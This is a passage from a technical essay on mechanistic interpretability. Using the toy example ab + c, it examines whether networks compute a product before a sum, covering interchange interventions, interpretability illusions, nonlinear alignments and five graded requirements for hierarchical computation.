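| The same direction, minus the part that the relevant attention heads don't read | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% |

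The direction in the MLP looks suspicious, because swapping it had a large effect while swapping the entire layer had almost none. Most of the direction's effect also came from a part of it that has no influence by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

The same check works on the mixed network with an extra, unused unit that holds 10c. Removing that unit from the probe's direction leaves only the direction of the answer, and the swap then gives 12, the source's answer, instead of the misleading 9.04.

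In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, since Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the three units of their small example makes the "illusory" direction the ordinary one.

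The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a strong effect can't be evidence that the layer learned something. The two sides may not disagree much, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

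### Why the alignment has to be simple

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the activations. If we allowed any invertible transformation, we could find the product even in the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. For example, if a network computes ab + c correctly and b is never zero, we can rewrite its inputs (a, b, c) as (ab, b, c) without losing information, because dividing ab by b gives back a.

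Our translation replaces a with the product ab, so the base (2, 3, 4) becomes (6, 3, 4) and the source (5, 1, 7) stays the same. Swapping in the source's first coordinate changes (6, 3, 4) to (5, 3, 4). Translating back gives a = 5/3, and the network outputs (5/3) × 3 + 4 = 9, as the algorithm predicts. The same procedure works for every pair of inputs. But we computed the product in our translation, before the network had done anything.

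*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. If a network solves a task and every layer keeps different inputs distinct, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some reversible translation makes the network match that algorithm under swaps. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that each layer can produce every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

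The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't solve the task. With flexible nonlinear alignments, swap accuracy exceeded 80% on hierarchical equality even in untrained networks, and reached 100% on naming the recipient in untrained language models.

The mixed network's hidden layer is an exception because it maps some different inputs, such as (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), to the same activations. If the base input has c = 4, the algorithm gives 2 + 4 = 6 after swapping in the product from the first input and 0 + 4 = 4 after swapping in the product from the second. The network has to give the same output in both cases, so no alignment at that layer, however complicated, can match the algorithm.

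One answer to the problem is to keep alignments linear. Sutter and colleagues tested this with two formulas that always agree:

- (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R)
- Q AND (P OR R)

These two formulas are the logical counterparts of ab + bc and b(a + c). Training networks to respond correctly to swaps made one network use the first formula and another use the second. Linear alignments matched the formula each network used with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, but reached only about 0.75 and 0.65 for the other formula. Nonlinear alignments matched both formulas almost equally well. So linear alignments can distinguish between two ways of computing the same function, at least when training has put the intermediate values into one layer.

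Another answer is to test alignments on new material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted alignments with one set of names and tested them with another, the nonlinear alignment failed on an untrained language model but remained perfect on the trained one.

Linear alignments still need to be compared with untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues found that their search did no better than chance in small untrained networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues also note that some information in networks may not be linear, and conclude that researchers must choose the type of alignment case by case.

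### Scores that hide a pattern

An accuracy of 80% could mean that an alignment is roughly right for all inputs or exactly right for some of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by linking two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted result, then looking for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.

Their first test is close to ab + c, with AND in place of the product and OR in place of the sum. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each o compares two input tokens. They trained the model only on inputs and answers, and it got 99.7% of new examples right.

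At one early position, the learned directions seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of 0.78. Sorting the inputs by whether o₁ AND o₂ was true suggested that the directions carried only o₃, which equals the answer when o₁ AND o₂ is false. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, directions that carry only o₃ would score 0.81 when tested for the answer, close to the observed 0.78.

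They then searched for o₁ AND o₂ and found a nearly perfect alignment at a later position. From this they concluded that the model computes the AND and then the OR, rather than using the equivalent formula (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). This is probably the best evidence that a trained network can compute something like a product before something like a sum, although GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of text before the task.

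The method also helps with larger tasks. In a model that had to retrieve an item from a list of ten groups, an explanation based on the group's position worked well for the first three groups and the last, but not for the six in between. For ab + c, a part that carries only c would appear to carry the answer in every swap between inputs with the same product. Sorting the inputs would reveal the error, because each group would contain a single product.

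### Five requirements, from weak to strong

The evidence that a network computes ab + c in two steps can come in roughly this order of strength:

1. **A probe can read the product better than the baselines allow.** This shows that the layer has combined a and b, and that training helped.
2. **The product is present before the answer.** This rules out a probe that gets the product by subtracting c from the answer.
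3. **The part that carries the product stays the same when the factors change but the product doesn't**, for example from 2 × 6 to 3 × 4. This rules out a stored pair of factors.
4. **The product mediates the effect of a and b.** Later steps depend on the factors only through this part, so every swap of it gives the predicted output. If half of the product took another route, a swap from (5, 1, 7) into (2, 3, 4) would give 9.5 instead of 9.
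5. **The network reuses the same part for new combinations or other tasks.** This shows that the product is a general step and not a peculiarity of one set of examples.

A network that meets the first four requirements computes in stages, with later steps depending on a and b only through the p it has already formed. Darade and Thorat's base-conversion transformers failed the fourth requirement at the position they tested, where the quotient could be read but had no effect on the answer. Kantamneni and colleagues' four criteria cover whether a quantity can be read from the network and whether the network uses it, but not order or reuse.

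Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) give a good example of reuse in *Assign and Add*. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36. The additions were modulo 59, and some used only numbers. About 30% of the possible pairs of numbers never appeared in training, either written directly or assigned to variables. The model got 99.4% of these right. It also got 99.6% right when variables appeared in places where they had never appeared during training.

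Attention looks up the number assigned to each variable, and the second layer's MLP adds the two numbers. For a given pair of numbers, the vector that enters the MLP is almost the same whether the problem states them directly or through variables. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part that adds and gave it every pair of numbers, it added 99.94% of them correctly. The model learned to add before it learned to look up variables, then used the same addition for both kinds of problem.

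The intermediate quantity in this task is a number that the model looks up, which is easier than computing a product. Training also included plain additions, so the model could learn the second step separately. The internal analysis covers one trained network, although a second training run showed the same accuracy pattern.

To test whether the computation of ab + c is hierarchical, we can keep the hidden layer and change only the readout, so that the network has to compute ab − c. This is a better test than checking answers on new combinations, because the mixed network also gets those right. The separated network can compute ab − c with the readout (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄)/4, which gives (25 − 1 − 25 + 9)/4 = 2 for a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4. The mixed network can't, because every weighted sum of its hidden units has the same coefficient for ab as for c.

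The next table applies all five requirements to the hidden layers of the two networks, with standard normal inputs for the probe scores.

| Requirement | Separated network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Readable above the baselines | Yes, R² is 1 | No, R² is 0.5, the same as from the answer alone |
| Present before the answer | No, both are readable in the same layer | No |
| Unchanged when only the factors change | Yes, for h₁ − h₂ | No part carries the product |
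| Mediates the effect of a and b | Yes, every swap of h₁ − h₂ works | No |
| Reused | Yes, also for ab − c | Only in the sense that new combinations give right answers |

The separated network meets every requirement except order, so a network can meet later requirements on the list without meeting all the earlier ones. Whether the separated network fails on order depends on what counts as the answer being present. A probe can read the answer from the hidden layer, but the network adds the product and c only at the output. Causal abstraction tests where the network adds them, and by that standard the separated network follows the two-step algorithm exactly.

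### Is "hierarchical" a matter of degree?

The separated network can correctly be described as adding four squares or as computing a product and then a sum. A critic could object that the second description applies only because we grouped the squares that way. *Causal Abstraction* compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and people explain what happens with a few large ones. We can inspect all of a network's weights, so we already know every low-level fact about it. An explanation in terms of a product and a sum leaves out most of those facts, but it is useful if it still predicts what interventions will do.

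More than one such explanation can be true. Both example networks also match an algorithm that never forms the product:

- u = (a + b)² + (c + 1)²
- v = (a − b)² + (c − 1)²
- y = (u − v)/4

For (2, 3, 4), u is 50 and v is 10. Replacing u with its value for (5, 1, 7), which is 100, should give (100 − 10)/4 = 22.5. We get 22.5 in the separated network by replacing h₁ and h₃ with their values for (5, 1, 7), and in the mixed network by doing the same with h₁ and h₂. The mixed network is therefore hierarchical too, but its intermediate quantities are u and v, so calling a network hierarchical tells readers very little unless we also name the algorithm.

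The match can also be partial. Across the rotated networks between the separated and mixed ones, the product gradually becomes harder to read, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. *Causal Abstraction* treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, with swap accuracy as one way to measure it.

But in the mixed network, two inputs with different products produce identical hidden-layer activations, so the hidden layer does not represent the product, whatever level or cut-off we choose.
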